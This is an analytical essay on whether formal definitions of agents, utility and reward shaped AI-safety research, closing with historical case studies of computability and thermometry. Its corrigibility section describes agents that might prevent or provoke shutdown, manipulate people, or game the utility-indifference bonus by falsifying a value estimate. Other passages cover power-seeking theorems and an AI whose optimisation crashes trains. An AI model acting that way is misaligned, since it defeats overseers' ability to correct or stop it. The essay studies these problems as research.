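Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made an early and radical repair to AIXI. They first let the agent share its storage with the environment, then had the environment do all of the agent's computing. The agent becomes a block of memory on a computer, and the environment runs it, limits it and can overwrite it. The lever that drops a weight on the agent is no longer a special case, because it is one more way for the environment to change the block. The model keeps AIXI's list of possible environments and a score to maximize, but the maximizing is now done by whoever writes the block's initial contents, and that person is still outside the environment.

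Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They prefer a repair that MIRI researchers published in 2015, which gives AIXI and its possible environments access to a "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines using the same device will do. If a machine asks what it is about to output and then does the opposite, no definite answer would be right, so the oracle answers at random. With such an oracle, AIXI can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. It still has unlimited computing power, though, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would handle improving itself.

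A later variant, Self-AIXI (2023), is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct change, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions and the world's responses with a single distribution, as if the same laws produced both. People had usually assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analyzed it in detail.

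Wyeth and Hutter's results on joint AIXI are mixed. Even in a simple world where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0, there is a sequence of actions, one that no computer could generate, on which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the right reward. The failure involves the probability that the distribution reserves for the interaction ending, which means the probabilities of the next symbols can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment of the relevant kind, but it also removes the only part of the mathematics that could have represented the agent's end. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the problem.

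Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, keep the division between agent and environment but don't fix it in advance. A frame is a table whose rows are things the agent could do and whose columns are ways the environment could be. Each cell is a possible world. With the rows "carry an umbrella" and "leave it" and the columns "rain" and "sun", there are four worlds. The agent counts as able to observe the rain only if the table also has rows for "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun". Observation is therefore defined by the table, with no need for an input tape. People can draw different tables over the same worlds, so the boundary between agent and environment is a choice. Within any one table, however, the agent still picks a row and the environment separately supplies a column.

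Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) gives up the boundary more completely. Its agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the results of computations, and it locates itself by working out which worlds run its program. It still tries to minimize a loss, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. The theory also has a new problem, called the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can never count an additional computation as bad, which seems wrong if that computation is a mind in pain. Few people are able to check a revision like this. One reader gathered that Cartesian models escape the problem but could not follow why, having forgotten the new symbols soon after reading their definitions.

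### The missing agent in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, is a much larger field than the one around AIXI, and some of its own researchers think it has a similar blind spot. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no clear equivalent for an agent. The standard environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A popular algorithm such as Q-learning is one example of what could be inside an agent, not a general account of what an agent is.

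They call this neglect the "environment spotlight". Their second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. This follows fairly naturally from the standard model, since every Markov decision process has at least one best policy, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. (The third dogma, that every goal amounts to maximizing reward, concerns values more than agents.) They would rather study agents that keep adapting. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes this proposal for making no use of the long history of evolutionary algorithms, and adds that researchers in artificial life have worked on agency for decades.

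Abel and colleagues explain that the field began with Markov models because they came with efficient algorithms and proofs that learning would converge. Researchers simply opened their papers with a decision process, and few ever argued that agents don't matter. This is close to what the lock-in argument predicts, except that the cause was convenience rather than attachment to a formula. However, this is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how much research was misdirected. Abel and colleagues also say that all three dogmas helped to build the field, and still think reinforcement learning could become the general science of agents.

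Their paper complicates the case for blaming AIXI in particular. They credit Hutter with having long studied reinforcement learning in the most general setting and name his work among the inspirations for moving beyond the field's conventions.

### Who noticed, and when

Hutter thought he was freeing AI from an earlier frame. In his 2012 account, which he admits is a caricature, AI researchers settled early on deductive logic and could not get the field's foundations right, while Ray Solomonoff's probabilistic approach lost out. In his 2000 paper, he said AIXI's major drawback was that no computer can run it. Under "the big questions" he discussed whether physics is computable, whether evolution has stored knowledge that no short program could replace, and consciousness, none of which concerns the agent's place in the world.

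By 2012 Hutter was asking what would happen if someone put an AIXI brain in a humanoid robot and released it into society. He asked whether it would kill itself, copy itself or improve itself, and said that many of these questions were essentially unexplored. His provisional answers are the best evidence I have found that the frame shaped people's thinking.

For example, he wrote that AIXI would probably commit suicide if its upbringing led it to expect heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, but not if it expected hell. This treats death as another stream of rewards. He also expected AIXI to improve itself because this would increase its reward, although the equation does not represent an improved agent.

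Laurent Orseau's recollection also supports the charge of delay. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that people who work with robots know the real world isn't dualist, and that embedding the agent was "an obvious thing to do", but that to his knowledge nobody had done it before, at least from that point of view. So researchers apparently took twelve years to make an obvious step. They took twenty-five to reach the direct modification that Wyeth and Hutter examined, which the two call seriously neglected.

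Other dates weaken the case. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian were studying the best program for a machine with limited resources in 1994, before AIXI existed. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code when it can prove that the new code is better. Markov decision processes, which date from 1957, already divided agent from environment, so that division would probably have shaped research without Hutter. Very few people worked on any of this, so a gap of twelve years may mean only that nobody had got round to it. Informal objections may also have come earlier than the published ones.

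The first formal treatment of embedding also came from researchers who had worked with AIXI. In 2011, as MIRI recounts, Ring and Orseau used AIXI-like models to show that some advanced agents would seize control of their own inputs, much as rats do when scientists let them stimulate their own brains. They published their work on embedding the following year. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares started with the problems that Solomonoff and Hutter had formalized and asked what the equivalent problems would be for an agent that its universe contains and computes. These researchers used the old definition to identify what needed to change.

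Exactness exposed some parts of the gap but not others. Roboticists already knew, without an equation, that a falling weight can destroy a computer. The formalism may well have delayed work on that kind of problem by giving people a way to talk about death as low reward. But it takes an exact definition to show that a world with two AIXIs is missing from the list, or that a sensible-looking program will take the smaller banknote because of what it has proved. It is hard to see how people would have started on problems like these without the formalism.

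Noticing the gap also took less time than repairing it. Each repair between 2012 and 2025 dropped part of the standard model, such as the private working tape or the single boundary, and kept much of the rest. This could be because the concepts have to change together and people can only manage a few at a time, or because embedded agency is simply a hard problem. We can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

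## Did utility functions and rewards narrow the study of values?

AIXI maximizes a sum of numbers, and most of the repaired versions also maximize some score. Redrawing the boundary between agent and world therefore leaves open whether a single number can represent what someone values. People who believe that a single number is enough usually rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

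### From four axioms to a number

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, in which each outcome has some probability. (A sure apple counts as a lottery too.) Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
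- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z, however the coin is weighted.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom lets us assign the utilities. Suppose Ann likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If she finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between apple and chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers the banana. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit,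 but her preferences fix everything else. A utility function is therefore not ad hoc by John Wentworth's standard, because the requirements leave only one candidate apart from that choice of zero and unit.

The theorem doesn't force anyone to satisfy the axioms, however. The coherence argument is meant to show that very capable agents will satisfy them anyway, because others could exploit an agent that didn't. If Bob prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple, he will pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with what he started with. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the general argument as follows. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and isn't better in any way. Sufficiently advanced AI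 systems won't choose dominated strategies, so they will be expected utility maximizers. People often add that such systems would probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

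Completeness is a stronger assumption than it may look. An agent has to choose something, but it can lack a preference in two ways. Suppose Ann doesn't care which of two pots she gets, each with ten dollars in it. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, she will want that one, so she was indifferent. Now suppose she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and can't rank them. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

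The standard argument against gaps is that they allow someone to trade what she has for something she likes less. Call the egg with a dollar A+, the egg alone A and the album B. Ann prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. She has A+, and someone offers her B for it. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A, even though she knew about both offers in advance and could have kept A+.

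Thornley answers that Ann can follow a rule of never taking an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A+ when she swapped it for the album, and she considers A worse than A+, so she refuses to swap the album for A. Refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to the album.

He also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose Ann has turned down X and can now choose only Y or Z. If she considers Y worse than X, the rule requires her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she considered Z worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also consider Z worse than X. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so with foresight she wouldn't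 have turned X down.

One commenter under Thornley's essay replied that he would have to argue more strongly against completeness, and against other ways of showing that agents with gaps can lose out. There does seem to be another way. Suppose that a coin will decide which treasure Ann owns. On heads, she will have the egg and can swap it for the album plus a dollar. On tails, she will have the album and can swap it for the egg plus a dollar. Since she can't rank the egg and the album, she might refuse the swap in either case. But consider the two plans before the toss:

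| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | egg | album |
| Accept both swaps | album and a dollar | egg and a dollar |

Both plans give her an even chance of the egg or the album, but the second plan always includes a dollar. She should prefer it, by independence and transitivity. Thornley's rule doesn't help here, because she doesn't turn anything down before the coin lands.

Her other plans are to aim for the album either way, as an album lover would, or for the egg either way, as an egg lover would. Accepting both swaps is what an indifferent person would do. So once Ann rules out refusing both, she will act like someone with complete preferences, although her own preferences don't determine which of these people she will act like. The coherence argument therefore has some force against agents that can plan ahead and keep to the plan, but it doesn't show that they must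 have had a utility function to begin with.

Some people thought Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem" was unfair. As they use the term, a coherence theorem shows only that an agent that avoids a particular way of defeating its own aims is consistent in a corresponding way. Deciding what counts as defeating one's aims then requires judgment. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) gives a small example in which each action fully determines the next state and the agent's values concern only the final state. Restricting values to the final state rules out Rohin Shah's description of a twitching robot as an agent that maximizes utility by twitching.

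Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and makes a more modest claim, stated in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force could exist even without a theorem that every advanced agent will end up with a utility function. But using it to predict how a particular system will behave requires knowing how strong it is, which the axioms don't specify.

### What a reward can't express

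Reinforcement learning usually makes a stronger assumption than the theorem. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives at each step. This number is normally a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action.

David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some simple tasks have no such reward. Suppose a car passes through two towns, and its route doesn't depend on which side of the road it drives on. We don't mind whether it drives on the left ($a$) or the right ($b$), as long as it does the same in both towns. Let $r(1,a)$ be the reward for driving on the left in town 1, and so on. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the expected number of visits to each town, with later visits counting for less if the designer wants. The car that does $x$ in town 1 and $y$ in town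 2 has the expected total

$$V(xy) = d_1\,r(1,x) + d_2\,r(2,y)$$

The visits are the same whatever the car does, so

$$V(aa)+V(bb) = d_1[r(1,a)+r(1,b)] + d_2[r(2,a)+r(2,b)] = V(ab)+V(ba)$$

If both consistent policies scored higher than both inconsistent ones, their combined score would also be higher. Since the two combined scores are equal, no reward can rank the policies this way. For example, suppose a driver visits each town once, and driving on the left earns 3 in town 1 and 4 in town 2, while driving on the right earns 1 and 2. The consistent policies score 7 and 3, and the inconsistent ones both score 5. The designer can reward driving on the left everywhere, but can't reward driving on the same side everywhere regardless of which side it is.

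The original example asks for a different action in each state, and the same proof covers it. The limit extends beyond two-state examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general reason why no Markov reward captures "always go in the same direction". If two policies are both optimal, so is any policy that takes some of its actions from one and some from the other. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

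Bowling and colleagues explain the problem in terms of axioms. The original four give every complete history a utility, and one could define each step's reward as the utility it adds. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far. To get a Markov reward, they need a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same experience to the start of two histories may weaken the agent's preference between them but can't reverse it. The driving rule breaks this axiom because driving on the left in town 2 is better after driving on the left in town 1 and worse after driving on the right.

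The designer can solve the problem by giving the car a memory. "Town 2" becomes two states, "town 2, having driven on the left" and "town 2, having driven on the right", and the car gets a reward of 1 for staying on the same side. Both consistent policies now score 1 and both inconsistent ones score 0. The proof no longer applies because the car's first action affects which state it reaches next. Bowling and colleagues note that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) handles the original example by constructing a new state in this way. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a more general method, in which a small machine tracks the relevant part of the past and its memory becomes part of the state.

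This works when a fixed amount of memory is enough. A car that had to drive on each side equally often, over a journey of any length, would need to keep a count with no upper limit. The designer also has to know what the car should remember. If nobody had thought to value consistency, "town 1" and "town 2" would have seemed an adequate description of the world.

Some goals conflict with the original four axioms, not just the fifth. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with constraints, such as running a taxi service that earns as much as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. In this invented example, plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1. The company prefers A because B violates the constraint. But suppose the company will flip a coin, using plan C on heads and either A or B on tails. Plan C earns nothing and has a margin of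 +1. Combined with C, plan A earns 0.5 on average with a margin of 0.5, while B earns 1.5 with a margin of 0. Both combinations meet the constraint, so the company now prefers B. The independence axiom rules out this reversal. One could conclude that the axiom is too strict for real goals, or that the constraint is flawed because it lets cautious rides offset reckless ones.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a single Markov reward, but choosing among them takes more than picking the most general one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of stating an objective and finds five that can each express some rankings of policies that none of the other four can. Replacing the standard frame with any one of these would let people express some new goals but still exclude goals that the other four can express.

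### An agent that lets people switch it off

Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, is a harder test because it is a goal people actually need to specify. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

They built on utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010) introduced in *Utility indifference* with a more dramatic story. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong suggested making the AI not care whether the explosives go off.

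One version has two utility functions, $U_X$ for the ordinary task and $U_Y$ for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_X$. If somebody does, it gets $U_Y + \theta$, where

$$\theta = \max_a E[U_X \mid a] - \max_a E[U_Y \mid a]$$

Here $a$ ranges over the agent's possible actions. Suppose the best plan for the task is worth 100 and the best shutdown is worth 1. Without $\theta$, the agent would lose 99 if someone pressed the button, so it would try to prevent that. With $\theta = 99$, it gets 100 either way. If the designers had picked a fixed bonus of 150, the agent would try to get somebody to press the button. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reports that Soares and colleagues worried about an agent manipulating people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks this danger is less serious and that making an AI want to shut down is a promising approach,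 partly because a system that escaped human control would then switch itself off.

According to a technical note on utility indifference, an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein revealed a flaw in this version. The formula for $\theta$ subtracts a utility, which the note warns against ever doing. The likely reason is that the compensation, which was supposed to remove the agent's interest in the button, gives it an interest in a false estimate. With the numbers above, if the agent can get the formula to use −50 as the value of the best shutdown, $\theta$ rises to 150. The agent can then shut down in the normal way for 1 and receive a total of 151.

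Even a perfect $\theta$ would not meet every requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires the agent to have no desire to affect whether anyone presses the switch, and also to want to preserve the switch, including when it modifies itself. An agent that gets 100 either way has no reason to repair a broken switch. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to pass on its shutdown behavior to any systems it creates. They concluded that no proposal had yet met all their intuitive requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

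This fits Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's complaint that a utility function captures only part of the informal idea, in which the agent doubts even its own ways of correcting itself. The formula deals with one button that its designers chose in advance, and treats $U_X$ and $U_Y$ as correct. However, Soares and colleagues could list what was missing because they had a formula to compare with their intuitions, and they didn't change their requirements to suit the formula.

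Giving up completeness might help, and Thornley has pursued this idea in later work. Utility indifference makes shutting down and continuing equal in value, so a small bonus for either one breaks the tie. An agent with a preferential gap between a short life and a long one might not be swayed by such a bonus, just as the extra dollar didn't settle Ann's choice between the egg and the album. The agent would still need rules for choosing when it isn't sure whether anyone will press the button. But a researcher who believed that every capable agent must have complete preferences would probably not have considered this approach.

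### Counting goals that favor power

The utility frame also gave researchers a way to study instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power. Alex Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The core of the argument is counting how often each choice is optimal across possible rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. The same is true of any four different numbers, so in three-quarters of the possible assignments, the optimal agent stays on and keeps more outcomes available.

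This doesn't show which rewards people will write down, or whether training will produce an agent that maximizes them. If developers train an agent to shut down on request, its goals aren't a random draw from the 24. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner himself called objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the alignment properties people want.

Turner later went further in criticizing his own work. A critic had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and gave humans as an example. The brain that would be best for having descendants would probably contain enormous amounts of knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Turner disagreed at first, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting,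 for example as results about utility functions that a system uses in its own planning.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines how these theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence, and argues that the leading ones face five challenges. Thorstad's list of theorems includes 2023 work by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. A participant in one online discussion thought Krakovna's work better supported the claim that particular trained agents will seek power, because it addresses how they behave in situations unlike their training.

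Turner's change of mind is good evidence about lock-in because he described it himself. His proofs were correct, but he kept working on optimal policies even after someone told him what was wrong with how he was using them. His persistence resembles that of the chess players who believed they were looking for another solution. But his account is one person's recollection, and it also shows that someone can leave a frame in which he has proved his best-known theorems.

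### Preferences in place of values

Few of the people who train language models write down a utility function for human values. They ask people, or other models, which of two answers is better, and fit a reward to the choices. A common method assumes that if answer 1 has reward $r_1$ and answer 2 has reward $r_2$, a rater will pick answer 1 with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If 75% of raters pick answer 1, the fitted difference in reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If half do, it is 0. But a difference of 0 could mean that nobody cares which answer the model gives, or that half the raters insist on blunt answers and the other half on tactful ones. The fitted reward doesn't distinguish this disagreement about values from indifference.

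Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far the field relies on this approach. They began with four influential papers on training models from human feedback, collected 576 papers that cited them, and kept the 94 that were about value alignment. Two people read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximization in some form. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant.

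Some of these numbers are less surprising given how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All four starting papers are about learning from human judgments, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximization is built into this method. They also report that their readers agreed about 85% of the time, but the average over the questions in their table is about 70%. Agreement was good on whether a paper used preferences (85.5%) or utility maximization (84.2%), but only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53% of papers treated values as fixed deserves little weight.

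The 79% figure is the most relevant to premature formalization. Carnap advised people to clarify a concept informally before replacing it, and most of these papers apparently skipped that step. Skipping it would be defensible if the researchers claimed only to make models more helpful, which doesn't require a theory of values, but they also call the result value alignment.

Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize what they call the "preferentist" approach. They say it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI can be made safe by aligning it with data about preferences. They would instead study how people with limited time and knowledge evaluate things, weigh values against each other and act on the result. They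 treat a preference as something people arrive at for reasons. For example, two raters may both prefer an answer that refuses to help with a lie, one because she cares about honesty and the other because she fears getting caught. Their preferences would differ if nobody could detect the lie.

This is a strong objection to treating a list of choices as a full account of values. It is a weaker objection to utility functions, which could in principle give different values to honest and dishonest outcomes. But people's recorded choices may not reveal which function is right.

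Language models may also have something like preferences. Smart and colleagues quote *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claim that recent models have broad and coherent value systems, and that these fit the axioms of utility theory better as models become more capable. This is roughly what the coherence argument predicts. Smart and colleagues find it unsurprising, because developers train the models according to the same theory. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because rewarding a model for better answers doesn't obviously give it consistent preferences about events in the world. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models before and after this training. If larger models were more consistent even before it, the training couldn't be the whole explanation.

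The format of the questions also matters, because a model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't report a preferential gap. Suppose it picks the egg half the time and the album the other half. Someone who fits a utility function will conclude that it values them equally. But the model might just choose whichever option comes first, in which case reversing the order would reverse its answer, or it might have a gap. To test for a gap, a researcher could add a dollar to the egg. If the model still splits evenly, even though it reliably takes a dollar over nothing, a utility function describes it badly. A high consistency score means much less if the test gave the model no way to be inconsistent.

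### Did the frame hide these problems or help to find them?

It is hard to blame the mathematics for the neglect of completeness, which has been listed among the axioms since the 1940s. Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it in 1962, and Melvin Hausner had dropped continuity in 1953 to allow for utilities with several dimensions. In AI safety, however, the claim that any agent without a utility function is exploitable goes back, according to Thornley, to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who he says overlooked completeness. He thinks the error then went uncorrected for more than a decade. If he is right, people were attached to an informal summary of the mathematics and could have found the error by reading the theorems.

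Rewards are a more mixed case. Sutton had stated his hypothesis by 2004, and the proof about the two towns needs only a few lines of algebra, but Abel and colleagues didn't publish their examples until 2021. The delay suggests that few people had asked the question, perhaps because rewards worked well enough in practice. But asking it precisely produced a way to check individual tasks as well as a counterexample. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* describes efficient procedures that take a task and either construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a verbal description of a goal has left something out.

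Recent work still treats human values as a single function, and some of it yields reasons to be wary of maximizing one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who test an AI's values against human values and release it if the two disagree in few enough states of the world. In one example, the AI controls the switches for two trains:

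| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three outcomes out of four, but if it optimizes hard it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the number of states is finite and people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong state can let through an AI whose optimization leads to the worst outcome. This doesn't contradict Wentworth's bound, which assumed that the error was small everywhere, because the AI's error about the crash is as large as possible. The proof has the same weakness as Turner's theorems, since it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an AI. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit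 optimization, such as a system that picks at random from the best few percent of its options, so even people who represent values as a number can find reasons not to build a maximizer.

Utility functions and rewards seem to have narrowed research most where nobody described the goal in other terms. Abel and colleagues could prove that a reward failed to capture the driving rule because they had first described the rule as a set of acceptable policies. Soares and colleagues could see that their formulas fell short of corrigibility because they had listed what they wanted. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues read had no such description of values, so there was nothing to compare the fitted reward with except more preferences.

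## What happened when other fields formalized early or late?

We can't yet know which of today's definitions of agents and values will last. Other fields replaced an informal concept with mathematics long enough ago for us to see some of the results. Logicians did this with computation, physicists with temperature, economists with development and, more recently, computer scientists with fairness.

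### Defining a mechanical method

The logician Stephen Kleene points out in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that mathematicians used step-by-step methods of calculation for more than two thousand years before anyone defined exactly what such a method is. They did have a good informal idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an "effective" method, such as long multiplication, has finitely many exact instructions and gives its result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

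The phrase "no insight or ingenuity" is vague, but for a long time this hardly mattered. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula is provable in a standard system of logic, and they expected one to exist. If someone had found one, other logicians could have recognized it as effective without a definition. But to prove that no such method exists, logicians had to rule out every possible one, so they needed to know exactly what counts as effective.

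Alonzo Church first proposed defining the computable functions as the "λ-definable" functions, which a person can evaluate by repeatedly substituting one expression for another. Kurt Gödel considered the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1934 he suggested a different class, the general recursive functions. Church and Kleene proved that the two classes were the same, but Gödel remained unconvinced that this was the right definition.

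The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* sets out Church's argument and a gap that later commentators saw in it. Church reasoned that calculating a value means proving a statement such as $f(3) = 8$ in some system of logic, and that if every step of such a proof is recursive, the function must be recursive too. The gap they saw was the assumption that every step must be recursive. One commentator, Robin Gandy, thought mathematicians might conceivably discover a new kind of rule whose steps were not. Church knew of this objection and told a logician who doubted him that a counterexample would require "an utterly new principle of logic", which he did not consider a real possibility.

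Alan Turing started instead from the person doing the calculation. Someone who calculates by rote can tell only so many symbols apart, keep only so much in mind and look at only a small part of the page at once. We can therefore divide any such calculation into tiny steps that a Turing machine can perform. In each step, it reads a symbol, perhaps replaces it, moves to a neighboring one and goes on to the next instruction. Gandy thought the analysis amounted to an informal proof, because it limits every possible step, including those of rules nobody has discovered. Gödel accepted it, and Church himself wrote that it made the match between Turing's definition and the ordinary idea of calculation "evident immediately".

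Turing also proved that his machines compute exactly the functions in Church's class. Such agreement is evidence that the definitions are right, because if Church, Gödel and Turing had chosen theirs arbitrarily, some function would probably fit one and not another. But several definitions can share a mistake, and Church's and Gödel's weren't fully independent, because Gödel was in Princeton with Church and Kleene in 1934. Gödel still had doubts after those two definitions were proved equivalent, and he changed his mind only when he saw why calculation has to take this form.

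Church's definition of calculability faced an obvious objection. Given a numbered list of all the functions it covers, one can define a new function by taking the $n$th function's value at $n$ and adding 1. If the first three functions give 4, 7 and 2 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the new one gives 5, 8 and 3, so it differs from each of them. If a person could always calculate the new function, the definition would have left out something calculable. The objection fails because some expressions on the list never produce a number, and no effective method can pick out all of those that do. Church used essentially this construction to prove that some problems have no effective solution.

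Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can solve Hilbert's decision problem. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic sentence about it from the 1938 edition of their book. The universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine, became the basic logical model of the modern computer.

Turing's definition did not require a method to finish in a reasonable time, which people also want. One effective way to check whether a formula of simple logic is always true is to try every combination of "true" and "false" for its variables. With 100 variables there are $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists later built a separate theory of which calculations are feasible, and kept his definition.

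Emil Post, who was working on the same questions, objected to Church's use of the word "definition". He preferred "working hypothesis", because calling the idea a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Nobody has found a counterexample in the ninety years since, but Post was right that the idea still needed checking in 1936.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Early thermometer makers knew much less about their subject. Everyone could tell hot from cold, but scientists disagreed about what heat was. In 1693, Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* quote this complaint. They follow a 2004 book of the same name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

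To make their scales comparable, thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Melting ice was a promising candidate, but confirming that ice always melts at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer already known to be reliable.

Chang's answer starts with touch. If you hold one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then put both in lukewarm water, the first hand feels warm and the second feels cold. A thermoscope, a tube of liquid with no numbers on it, shows a single level. You believe the thermoscope over your hands, even though you first trusted it only because its liquid usually rose when things felt warmer. Under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", a new standard has to agree with the old one most of the time, but can then correct it.

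Thermoscopes in turn let people check which events were steady enough to serve as fixed points, and with fixed points they could mark numbers on the tube. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast explains it as starting an inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to refine and correct that position. For example, people used boiling water to mark their thermometers, then found with those thermometers that water in a clean, smooth vessel can get well above its usual boiling point before it boils. So scientists switched to the steam above the water, which is steadier.

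Even with good fixed points, thermometers disagreed between those points. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tested different liquids on a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated the "real" temperature of the mixture, and compared it with each thermometer's reading. At a calculated 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water only 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

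According to NYU's notes, his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every 5-degree rise. If hot water needed slightly more, a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water would settle above 40 degrees. To test this assumption, he would have needed a thermometer that he already knew was accurate in the middle of the scale.

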